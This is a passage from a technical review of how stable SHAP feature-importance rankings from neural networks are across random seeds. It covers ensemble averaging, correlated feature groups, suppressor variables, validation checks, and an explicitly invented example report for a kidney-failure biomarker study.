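| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
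| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| Simulated, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |

Averaging helped most where single models were least stable. The breast cancer gain probably overstates how much averaging reduces the variation caused by seeds alone, because the standard workflow retuned its model in every run and could end up with different settings.

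Much of DASH's procedure seems optional. On the linear simulations, plain seed averaging did as well as DASH. On the breast cancer data, a random selection from the 200 varied models, made after the accuracy filter, scored 0.919. Selecting for diversity therefore added almost nothing, and the varied settings probably explain most of DASH's advantage over seed averaging. On the superconductor data, averaging the most accurate models scored 0.976, higher than DASH.

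Seed averaging did slightly better than DASH on short lists. In the linear simulation with correlation 0.9, the overlap between top-five lists was about 0.55 for the best single model, 0.86 for DASH and 0.92 for seed averaging, although the difference between DASH and seed averaging was not statistically significant.

Averaging cannot remove all the variation that comes from the choice of patients. Caraker and colleagues tested DASH on seven simulated datasets, each combined with seven model seeds. It cut the variation due to the model seed by 86%, but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. After averaging, the dataset accounted for 74% of the remaining variation. Even a ranking averaged over 100 networks could therefore change in a new study.

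Repeating the SHAP calculation on one model also does not help. In another simulation, Caraker and colleagues found that single models reversed the order of correlated features 16% to 19% of the time, and recalculating SHAP values on resampled rows did not change that rate. Averaging 25 models lowered it to between 3% and 4%.

### Fifty models and a flip rate of zero

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues also tested averaging on the least stable pair of features in the breast cancer data, largest perimeter and largest area. They trained 50 boosted-tree models and measured the flip rate when averaging over different numbers of models.

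| Models in the average | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 5 | 43.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% |
| 25 | 29.8% |
| 50 | 0% |

The flip rate at 50 models has to be zero, because there were only 50 models to draw from. Without repeats, there is only one way to choose all 50, so every average is the same. Two columns of random numbers would also give a flip rate of zero, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that 50 models resolve the order, with perimeter slightly ahead.

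Their formula supports this reading. They put the pair's gap at about 0.15 standard deviations, which requires about 120 models. With that gap, two averages of 50 newly trained models each would disagree about 25% of the time. The figure for 25 models may also be too low, since two sets of 25 drawn from the same 50 share about half their members. The formula predicts 35% for two entirely new sets.

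The average importances over all 50 models were 0.940 for perimeter and 0.901 for area. This gap is 0.15 standard deviations, and the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.03 to 0.11. The interval includes zero, so the order is still uncertain and it is better to report a tie. The general advice that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1% comes from simulated data and does not hold for this pair.

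### Evidence from neural networks

The $1/M$ rule applies to any kind of model, but few studies have directly tested averaged SHAP rankings from deep networks. Caraker and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and expect them to need larger ensembles than trees do. Older studies tested related ideas with other importance scores.

In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a network from five random seeds on each of two image datasets and computed feature importance scores after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Averaging each run's scores across epochs made the five runs agree much better on handwritten digits, but only slightly better on photographs of objects.

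They then simulated data with 1,000 samples and 500 features, 25 of which affected the outcome. They compared each feature with its knockoff, an artificial copy that keeps the correlations between features but has no link to the outcome. They selected a feature if its importance exceeded its knockoff's by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 20%. Three network depths, 100 penalty strengths and 300 epochs gave 90,000 snapshots for each simulated dataset. At one signal strength, the snapshot with the lowest validation error found 52.7% of the true features. Averaging the 500 snapshots with the lowest error raised this to 55.9%, and favouring snapshots with unusual scores raised it to 60.0%.

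These gains are modest, perhaps because many of the 500 snapshots come from neighbouring epochs of the same run. These snapshots share their initial weights, so the variance falls much more slowly than $1/M$.

Gyawali and colleagues also analysed 7,596 proteins from 675 people, with and without Alzheimer's disease. The best snapshot selected 46 proteins, and the average of the 100 most accurate snapshots selected 60. The average of all 4,000 snapshots selected only 8, because many of them came from poorly trained networks. This is a good reason to apply the accuracy tolerance before averaging. The rise from 46 to 60 is weaker evidence that averaging improves selection, since nobody knows which of these proteins matter.

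Parameter averaging combines the networks' weights instead of their importance scores. In *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking*, Uçar and Hajiramezanali (2022) trained a shallow network that weights each feature, together with a classifier that uses the weighted features. They did this with ten seeds and averaged the parameters of the ten weighting networks. In their artificial dataset, three of ten features determined the class, for 45%, 35% and 20% of the samples. The averaged network ranked these three in the right order in all ten repetitions, compared with four for TabNet, a deep network for tables, and five for a gradient-based method. But each repetition of their method combined ten networks, while the competing methods used one, so the comparison supports averaging in general rather than parameter averaging in particular.

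The method worked less well when the weighting network had five hidden layers. A likely reason is that hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose two networks both compute $2x_1 + x_2$. In one, the first hidden unit passes on $x_1$ with an outgoing weight of 2, and the second passes on $x_2$ with a weight of 1. In the other, the two units are swapped. Averaging the weights makes each hidden unit $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ with an outgoing weight of 1.5, so the combined network computes $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. The feature $x_1$ ranks first in both original networks but ties with $x_2$ in the averaged one. Averaging SHAP values avoids this problem because they belong to input features, which have a fixed order. Uçar and Hajiramezanali also name strong correlation between features as a limitation, and their artificial features were drawn without any.

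Researchers working with molecular data adopted ensembles early. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (2025; first version 2021), Janizek, Dincer and colleagues explain an ensemble of models to find the gene expression patterns behind effective drug combinations.

The formula allows a rough estimate for the MLPs that Caraker and colleagues trained on breast cancer data. Eight of the 20 networks (40%) put largest perimeter and largest area in the less common order. If the gap is normally distributed, that rate corresponds to $\Delta/\sigma = 0.25$, and about 43 networks would be needed. But with only 20 networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20%, where four networks would be enough, to 50%, where no number would be.

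### What an average can hide

An averaged ranking may not match the ranking from any single network. Suppose protein P has an importance of 0.40 in half the networks and 0 in the rest, while protein Q has 0.20 in all of them. Both average 0.20, although no network ranks them equal. Publishing the standard deviations (0.20 and 0) or the top-$k$ counts alongside the averages would show the difference.

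Researchers can answer part of this objection by also averaging the networks' predictions. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) explains that SHAP values are linear in the model. With the same background, the average of several networks' SHAP values therefore equals the SHAP value of a combined model that averages their outputs. A hospital that uses the combined model can publish a ranking that describes the model in use. The combined model may also predict better. In the paper's experiment on simulated data, five MLPs had errors between 0.47 and 0.62, and the average of their predictions had an error of 0.42. However, every prediction requires running all the networks.

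This equality holds only for signed SHAP values. If a feature has a SHAP value of 0.3 for a patient in one network and −0.3 in another, its average absolute value is 0.3, but its SHAP value in the combined model is 0. Whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging matters most for features with no real effect. If such a feature's SHAP values are normally distributed around zero across networks with standard deviation $s$, averaging their absolute values gives an importance of about $0.8s$, however many networks there are. Averaging the signed values of 25 networks and then taking the absolute value gives about $0.16s$ on average.

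*First-Mover Bias* uses the name DASH for averaging signed SHAP values, and *The Attribution Impossibility* uses it for averaging importances. The ensemble-size formula applies directly only to averaged importances. Once the SHAP values exist, calculating both averages takes little compute. If the two differ greatly for a feature, the networks disagree about its direction or its SHAP values are mostly noise.

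### Scoring correlated features as a group

When several features carry the same information, a study can rank the group instead of its members. The simplest score adds the members' SHAP values for each patient before taking absolute values:

$$I_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j \in g}\phi_j(x^{(r)})\Bigr|.$$

If networks merely divide the credit within the group differently, this score stays the same. It needs no new SHAP calculation.

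Another option is to treat the group as one player in the Shapley formula, so that its members are always present or absent together. SHAP then never builds hybrid rows in which two nearly identical features have conflicting values, which removes one cause of disagreement between networks. Grouping also reduces the computation, since ten groups have only 1,024 coalitions, few enough for KernelSHAP to evaluate them all.

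The two scores can differ when a group interacts with other features. If $f = x_1x_2x_3$ and the row $(1,1,1)$ is explained against a background of zeros, each feature has a SHAP value of 1/3, so adding the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the group a score of 2/3. Treating the group as one player alongside $x_3$ gives it a score of 1/2. A study should choose one score in advance and use it for every network.

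Group scores suit data such as the Taiwanese credit records, which contain six consecutive monthly bills per customer. Caraker and colleagues found that when they averaged 25 boosted-tree models, the order of two bills with a correlation of 0.95 still flipped 16% of the time. The importance of recent bills as a group is a more stable finding than the importance of either month's bill. For such cases, they recommend reporting the group's total importance and describing its members as interchangeable.

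The analyst has to define the groups, and the definition affects the ranking. Caraker and colleagues group features with correlations above 0.5. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, chaining the pairs puts all three in one group, although the correlation between A and C could be as low as −0.28. Large groups also tend to score higher because they have more members. A laboratory that wants to block one protein still has to choose it from the group, using cost, known biology or an experiment on several members.

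### Reporting only the orderings that good networks share

Laberge and colleagues keep the individual features but replace the complete ranking with a partial order. They place one feature above another only if every good model does so, and leave all other pairs unordered.

In their example, the outcome depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ in exactly the same way, less on $x_3$, and not at all on $x_4$. For a row in which all four features have the same value, the combined model gave $x_2$ a SHAP value of 4.65 and $x_1$ a value of 3.90, so an averaged ranking puts $x_2$ first. Four of the five networks also put $x_2$ first, but the second most accurate one put $x_1$ first. A four-to-one majority is weak evidence that $x_2$ matters more, because if each of five networks ranked the two features at random, they would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. The partial order places both features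 above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above $x_4$, but correctly leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unordered.

If all networks rank one feature above another, that feature's average importance is also higher. A study can therefore publish an averaged ranking and mark the orderings on which all networks agree, since these will always match the averaged ranking.

Requiring unanimity can discard orderings that nearly all networks share. If 1% of networks reverse a pair, the chance that at least one of 100 networks does so is 63%, and the partial order then omits that pair's ordering. Widening the accuracy tolerance can also remove orderings. Requiring 95% agreement is more practical, but the resulting orderings may not be transitive. If 95% of networks put A above B and 95% put B above C, as few as 90% may put A above C.

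Laberge and colleagues' method can search all near-optimal models for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. With neural networks, an analyst has only the ones already trained. These leave out some good models, so the analyst will keep some feature orderings that a full search would reject.

Caraker and colleagues also tried ranking only pairs of features whose confidence intervals did not overlap. In the simulation where averaging 25 models left a flip rate of 3% to 4%, this reduced the rate to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but only about 55% of the pairs could be ranked.

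A set of 1,000 proteins has 499,500 pairs, too many to list. A laboratory that can test 20 proteins could instead sort all 1,000 by whether they rank in the top 20 in every network, some networks or none.

### Regularising the training

The remedies so far leave the differences between networks in place, whereas regularisation is meant to make networks more alike by restricting what they can learn. It adds little computing time to each run. The lasso's penalty tends to keep only one of several correlated features, so it can produce rankings that look decisive even though the choice of feature was nearly arbitrary. Weight decay tends to spread credit across correlated features, but at common settings it may act too slowly to erase the effect of the initial weights.

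Uçar and Hajiramezanali tried dropout and a limit on the size of the weights. On their artificial data, neither reduced the variation between single networks much. On three other datasets, both made the parameter-averaged ranking more robust, and the weight limit worked better than dropout.

They applied dropout to hidden layers. Dropping input features may do more for interchangeable features, because it forces the network to manage without either one. Take the earlier linear model with two identical features, and drop each input with probability $q$ at every step, scaling up the ones that remain. On average this adds a penalty to the error:

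$$\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\,\bigl(w_1^2 + w_2^2\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the average of $x^2$. With $q = 0.2$ and $m = 1$, the penalty is 2,500 times as strong as a weight decay of 0.0001. Over the training length used for the spoken-letter networks, it would erase the initial difference between the weights, whereas weight decay would remove less than 2% of it. But it also shrinks the sum of the weights from 1 to 0.89, so the predictions become too small. Whether deep networks behave the same way is an open question, and a group can test it by training ten networks with input dropout and ten without.

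That comparison has to include accuracy, because a strong enough penalty makes every network predict the same constant. The SHAP values are then all zero, and so identical across seeds.

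## Checking a steady ranking against outside evidence and reporting it

Even networks that predict perfectly can agree on a misleading ranking. Suppose the networks have to predict the strength of a disease process, $z$. One protein measures it with noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and a second protein measures only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The noise is independent of the disease, so $x_2$ is useless as a predictor on its own. Yet the best model is

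$$f = x_1 - x_2 = z,$$

which is exactly right for every patient. A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor variable: it has no relation to the outcome, but a model can use it to cancel noise in another feature.

If both features average zero in the background, their SHAP values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$. If $z$ and $\eta$ are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, global importance is 1.78 for $x_1$ and 1.60 for $x_2$. So $x_2$, a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, gets 47% of the total. No other linear model predicts as well, so networks that find the best model will give the same ranking whatever the seed.

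Ensemble averaging can even rank the suppressor first. Suppose the data also contain an exact copy of $x_1$. Networks may divide the weight between the two copies in different proportions, but all of them must give $x_2$ a weight of −1. If each copy gets half the weight on average, its average importance is 0.89, and $x_2$ ranks first with 1.60.

Observational SHAP values don't solve the problem. The expected prediction is $0.2x_1$ when only $x_1$ is known and 0 when only $x_2$ is known, so

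$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[0 + (x_1 - x_2 - 0.2x_1)\bigr] = 0.4x_1 - 0.5x_2.$$

The suppressor still gets 41% of the global importance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar classification problem and found that both kinds of SHAP value assign importance to the suppressor. Williamson and Feng's population importance, measured by variance explained, assigns 40% to $x_2$ here because $x_2$ improves the best possible prediction.

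Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A blood marker for a disease may have different normal levels in men and women, even if the disease is equally common in both. A model that includes sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex is important to the model might wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

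*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test. Diabetes raises the reading by 40, and each unit of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. With a reading of 133, the probability of diabetes is 98% after a breakfast with 35 units of carbohydrate but only 2% after one with 85, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets negative Shapley values when intake is high, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes.

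To fix this, Martin and Haufe calculate how much a feature adds when an intervention sets the other features, rather than when someone merely observes them. Carbohydrate then gets no credit. The method requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features. It also requires a causal diagram, which a study of hundreds of proteins will rarely have. They tested it on data for eight proteins with a known causal diagram, predicting the level of one of them, PKA. The protein PKC had a slightly positive relation to PKA on its own, but its observational Shapley values were mixed or even negative. Its values under the new method stayed slightly positive.

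A simpler check is whether each leading feature is associated with the outcome on its own. In the example, the correlation with $z$ is 0.45 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Real suppressors may have some association of their own, so the direction of the association also matters. In another simulation by Martin and Haufe, people with a higher body mass index were more likely to have diabetes, but a high index had negative Shapley values. Such a reversal suggests that the model uses the feature partly to correct another one.

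Features that fail this check may still matter in combination, as in the earlier example of a product of two features that take the values 1 and −1. Martin and Haufe also use a product to make this point, but their features take the values 0 and 1, so each feature does predict the outcome on its own.

### Tests on data with known answers

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested how well explanation methods avoid marking suppressors as important. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each with 64 pixels. The class of an image affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and a separate source of noise affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right was therefore a suppressor, because it contained no information about the class but could help a model remove noise from the upper left.

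They trained logistic regressions and explained them with a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations. Even when classification was almost perfect, SHAP gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Overall, it separated real from irrelevant pixels moderately well. The best methods scored almost perfectly, and one of them calculates the covariance between each pixel and the model's output. In the two-protein example, that covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

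Koenen and Wright (2024) obtained much better results for SHAP with neural networks in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They simulated 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether the ten highest attributions for each row belonged to those ten. Over 500 repetitions, DeepSHAP was among the most reliable methods and did better than a general-purpose version of SHAP. In another simulation, with 200 networks and effects of different sizes, methods based on Shapley values tended to capture weak and moderate effects best.

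These results are compatible, because Koenen and Wright simulated features without correlations or interactions, so there was no shared noise for a suppressor to cancel. By contrast, *OmicsTransformer*, which presents a network for combining several types of molecular data, describes the features in such data as strongly correlated and affected by laboratory conditions and the mix of cells in a sample. Good performance on independent features is therefore weak evidence that SHAP will find the right proteins. It is unknown how often suppressors reach the top of real rankings, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues expect this to vary between fields.

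### Checks on a real study

They recommend that every field run simulations with realistic data. A group can keep its real protein measurements and replace only the outcome, for example with the sum of 20 chosen proteins plus noise. To plant a suppressor, it can then add a column of random numbers to one of the 20 proteins and include the same column as an extra feature. After running the whole procedure, the group counts how many of the 20 proteins it recovered and sees where the random column ranks. This estimates the method's error rate on similar data, but a real disease may not follow a simple sum.

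Shuffling the outcomes among patients and retraining shows how important a protein can look by chance. Comparing shares of total importance is best, because networks trained on shuffled outcomes may make more or less extreme predictions. If a protein's share is larger than the largest share in each of 99 shuffles, its p-value is 0.01, already corrected for the number of proteins. The network has then probably found a real pattern, though the protein's role in it remains unclear.

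Retraining without the top-ranked proteins, as in the test for interchangeable features, shows whether the other proteins can replace them. Researchers can also retrain on the top-ranked proteins alone, but they need to compare the result with those from random sets of proteins of the same size. The random-forest tests by Claborne and colleagues lacked this comparison.

Good prediction from the leading proteins doesn't show that they are the only useful ones. Suppose a disease raises the levels of 100 proteins, each with a correlation of 0.7 with its severity and its own independent noise. The average of any ten has a correlation of 0.95 with severity, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten. If we remove the ten that a network ranked highest, the average of the other 90 has a correlation of 0.99. Good prediction also doesn't show that the proteins cause the disease, because in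 this example the disease raises the levels of all 100.

A different type of model can show whether a ranking is peculiar to neural networks. If boosted trees trained on the same patients rank the same proteins highly, the ranking probably isn't. If the two models disagree, either may be the unstable one. Li and colleagues compared gene rankings across five partly overlapping training sets and found that simpler methods were generally steadier than deep networks. But three deep networks, including Pathformer and DeePathNet, were steadier than all the simpler methods. Agreement between models trained on the same patients can't rule out a shared error, such as a laboratory batch effect.

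A group can use an independent cohort to test several things. Explaining the existing networks' predictions for new patients, much as Tsai and colleagues did for university football matches, tests whether the ranking holds in another population. Retraining on the new cohort tests whether the same proteins rank highly with different data. Checking the chosen proteins for an association with the disease tests only those proteins, not the ranking used to choose them.

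Changing the patients affects the ranking even within one cohort. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* compared lists of the top 100 genes from repeated cross-validation, in which any two training sets share most of their patients. For one type of brain tumour, DeepSHAP was the steadiest of six methods, with a median overlap of just over 0.41 after correction for chance.

In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026), seeds agreed on a result that did not hold in other years. The study used boosted trees to weight explanations of field trials, and compared explanations of main effects with explanations of how genetic effects depend on the environment. The main effects had the higher similarity score in each target year from 2020 to 2024, but in 2019 all five seeds gave the reverse order. Only the weighting varied between seeds, so the test did not cover every source of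 uncertainty.

The most direct evidence that a protein drives a disease comes from an experiment that changes the protein. In the two-protein example, lowering $x_2$ alone would change the prediction but not the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that this is why methods that credit suppressors can't answer causal questions. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that using such methods to search for causes will systematically produce false positives. If changing the protein doesn't affect the disease, the SHAP values may still describe the network correctly, and the protein may still be useful for diagnosis.

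The suppressor $x_2$ would pass many of these checks. It keeps its rank across seeds, and other types of model can use it in the same way. Its importance should be higher with the real outcomes than with shuffled ones, because it helps the model predict the real outcomes. Removing it cuts the variance explained from 100% to 20%. It would also rank highly in a new cohort with the same noise. Only a test of its association with the disease and a laboratory experiment would reveal the problem.

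### How biomarker studies report SHAP

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural network for discovering metabolism-related biomarkers for lung adenocarcinoma*, used SHAP to choose genes that might serve as markers of a common lung cancer. They had 535 samples of tumour and 59 of other tissue. Before training, they narrowed the genes to 887 that were related to metabolism and differed in activity between the two kinds of tissue. They split the data randomly once, trained a network with three hidden layers and computed SHAP values with DeepExplainer.

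Of 887 genes, Fu and colleagues kept the 38 above a cut-off that they chose from a plot of the importances. These 38 had 58% of the total importance. They then selected ten of the 38 because a database listed interactions between them, so the final list depended on known biology as well as SHAP. The main text gives SHAP results for one network and doesn't mention other seeds, so it is unclear whether the group tried any.

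The reported accuracy is 99.7%, but a model that labelled every sample a tumour would reach 90%. The 99.7% also can't be the accuracy on the test set alone, because a single error among its roughly 119 samples would lower that to 99.2%. On a task this easy, many different networks and gene lists might do equally well.

The study's outside evidence is stronger for the genes than for the ranking. In each of five other cohorts, seven to nine of the ten genes were associated with survival, but the network had learned to distinguish tumours from other tissue, not to predict survival. In another dataset, eight of the genes each separated tumours from normal tissue with an AUC above 0.9. That supports their use as markers, but 4,376 genes had differed between the tissues in the original data, so other genes might have done just as well. Repeating both tests with random sets of ten genes drawn from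 the 887 would show how much SHAP contributed to the selection.

*Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Lung Adenocarcinoma and Squamous Cell Carcinoma* reports the explainer, the 100 randomly chosen background samples and the use of mean absolute values, all of which readers need to repeat the calculation. *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk* used SHAP values from an initial network to discard clinical variables, then refitted the network with the remaining 95 features. With this design, an unstable ranking can change the final model as well as its explanation.

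Some groups do retrain their models. OmicsTransformer used 20 independent training runs and reported which features were selected in every run and which in at least one, though its importance scores are not SHAP values. Both lists depend on the number of runs, because each extra run can only shorten the first and lengthen the second. Reporting the share of runs in which each feature was selected avoids this problem.

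*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.94 in the ranking of the top 20 features across 20 seeds, and the same seven features ranked highest in every run. The data were synthetic employee records. The paper describes the networks both as reinitialised and as retrained for 20 epochs from a saved checkpoint. If they all started from the checkpoint, they shared most of their training, and the agreement is probably higher than it would be with new initial weights.

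Stability checks seem to be rare. In *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies that trained models to predict known breast cancer subtypes. In 22 of them, the researchers applied an explanation method after training, usually SHAP. Only one study tested whether its explanations were stable, faithful or robust, and two checked their biological findings in outside data.

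The review also shows why agreement between papers may be weak evidence. Of the 70 studies it covers, 62 used the same patient cohort. Fifty-seven also predicted subtypes defined by a standard test of gene activity. All 57 gave their models gene activity data, and none reported removing the genes used in the test. A model could rank those genes highly because they define the subtypes, and the ranking could recur in every cohort without revealing any new biology.

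### A filled-in model report

A short table can give readers most of what they need to judge a ranking. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of results over repeated runs instead of a single SHAP run. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends confidence intervals, checks across subsets of the data and grouping of correlated features. The report should also state the range of settings tried and which random choices varied, since Bensmail and Apicella and colleagues found that these can affect which features rank highly.

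The study below is invented. It predicts kidney failure within a year from 300 blood proteins, in order to choose proteins for laboratory tests.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients | 1,500 in one saved split: 1,000 training, 250 validation, 250 test |
| Architectures | Two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units or 128 and 64 |
| Settings tried | Learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 and dropout from 0 to 0.3, tuned separately for each architecture |
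| Seeds | 30 per architecture; initial weights, batch order and dropout all varied |
| Networks kept | 51 of 60 (27 and 24), within 0.01 of the best validation AUC |
| Test AUC | 0.81 to 0.84; logistic regression reached 0.80 |
| SHAP calculation | DeepExplainer, 500 background patients, 250 test patients explained |
| Estimator noise | Ten new backgrounds for one network never changed more than one of its top 20 proteins |
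| Mean top-20 overlap | 0.79 within architectures, 0.77 between them (permutation test, p = 0.2) |
| Top-20 frequency | 11 proteins in all 51 networks, 8 in 26 to 50, and 15 in 1 to 25 |
| Correlated group | P7 and P12 (correlation 0.94): P7 in the top 20 of 38 networks, P12 in 31, both in 18, at least one in all 51 |
| Association with kidney failure | Found for 10 of the 11 proteins, but not for P31 |
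| Shuffled outcomes | 9 of the 11, including P31, exceeded the largest share in all 99 shuffles |
| Planted effects | Recovered 14 of 20 proteins; the planted suppressor ranked 6th |
| Second hospital | 600 patients, 30 retrained networks: 8 of the 11, including P31, in the top 20 of at least 27 networks |
| Laboratory experiments | None yet |

Of the 11 proteins that reached the top 20 in every network, seven remain candidates after considering the other rows, because they also recurred in the second hospital and were associated with kidney failure on their own. P31 recurred there too, but had no such association. It may be a suppressor, and the simulation shows that this procedure can rank suppressors highly. P7 and P12 deserve attention as a group, although neither reached the top 20 in every network.

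### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Beyond XAI* proposes a table of this kind for cancer biomarkers and drug targets. It argues that feature importance describes a combination of model, data and explanation method and is not direct evidence of a molecular cause. The claims below need different evidence, and strong evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
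|---|---|
| This network relied on protein P | SHAP values for that network, with the background stated and estimator noise and approximation error checked |
| Networks trained this way usually rank P highly | P's top-$k$ frequency across seeds and reasonable architectures of similar accuracy |
| P is more important than Q to these networks | A confidence interval for the average gap that excludes zero, reported with the flip rate |
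| P adds information that the other proteins lack | Lower accuracy on held-out patients after retraining without P, repeated over several seeds |
| P is associated with the disease | A direct test of P against the outcome, preferably in an independent cohort |
| These proteins predict better than others would | Comparisons with random sets of the same size and with networks trained without these proteins |
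| The model works in other hospitals | Accuracy of the unchanged model on patients from those hospitals |
| The ranking holds in other hospitals | Similar rankings from networks retrained on those patients |
| P drives the disease | An experiment that changes P and measures the effect on the disease |
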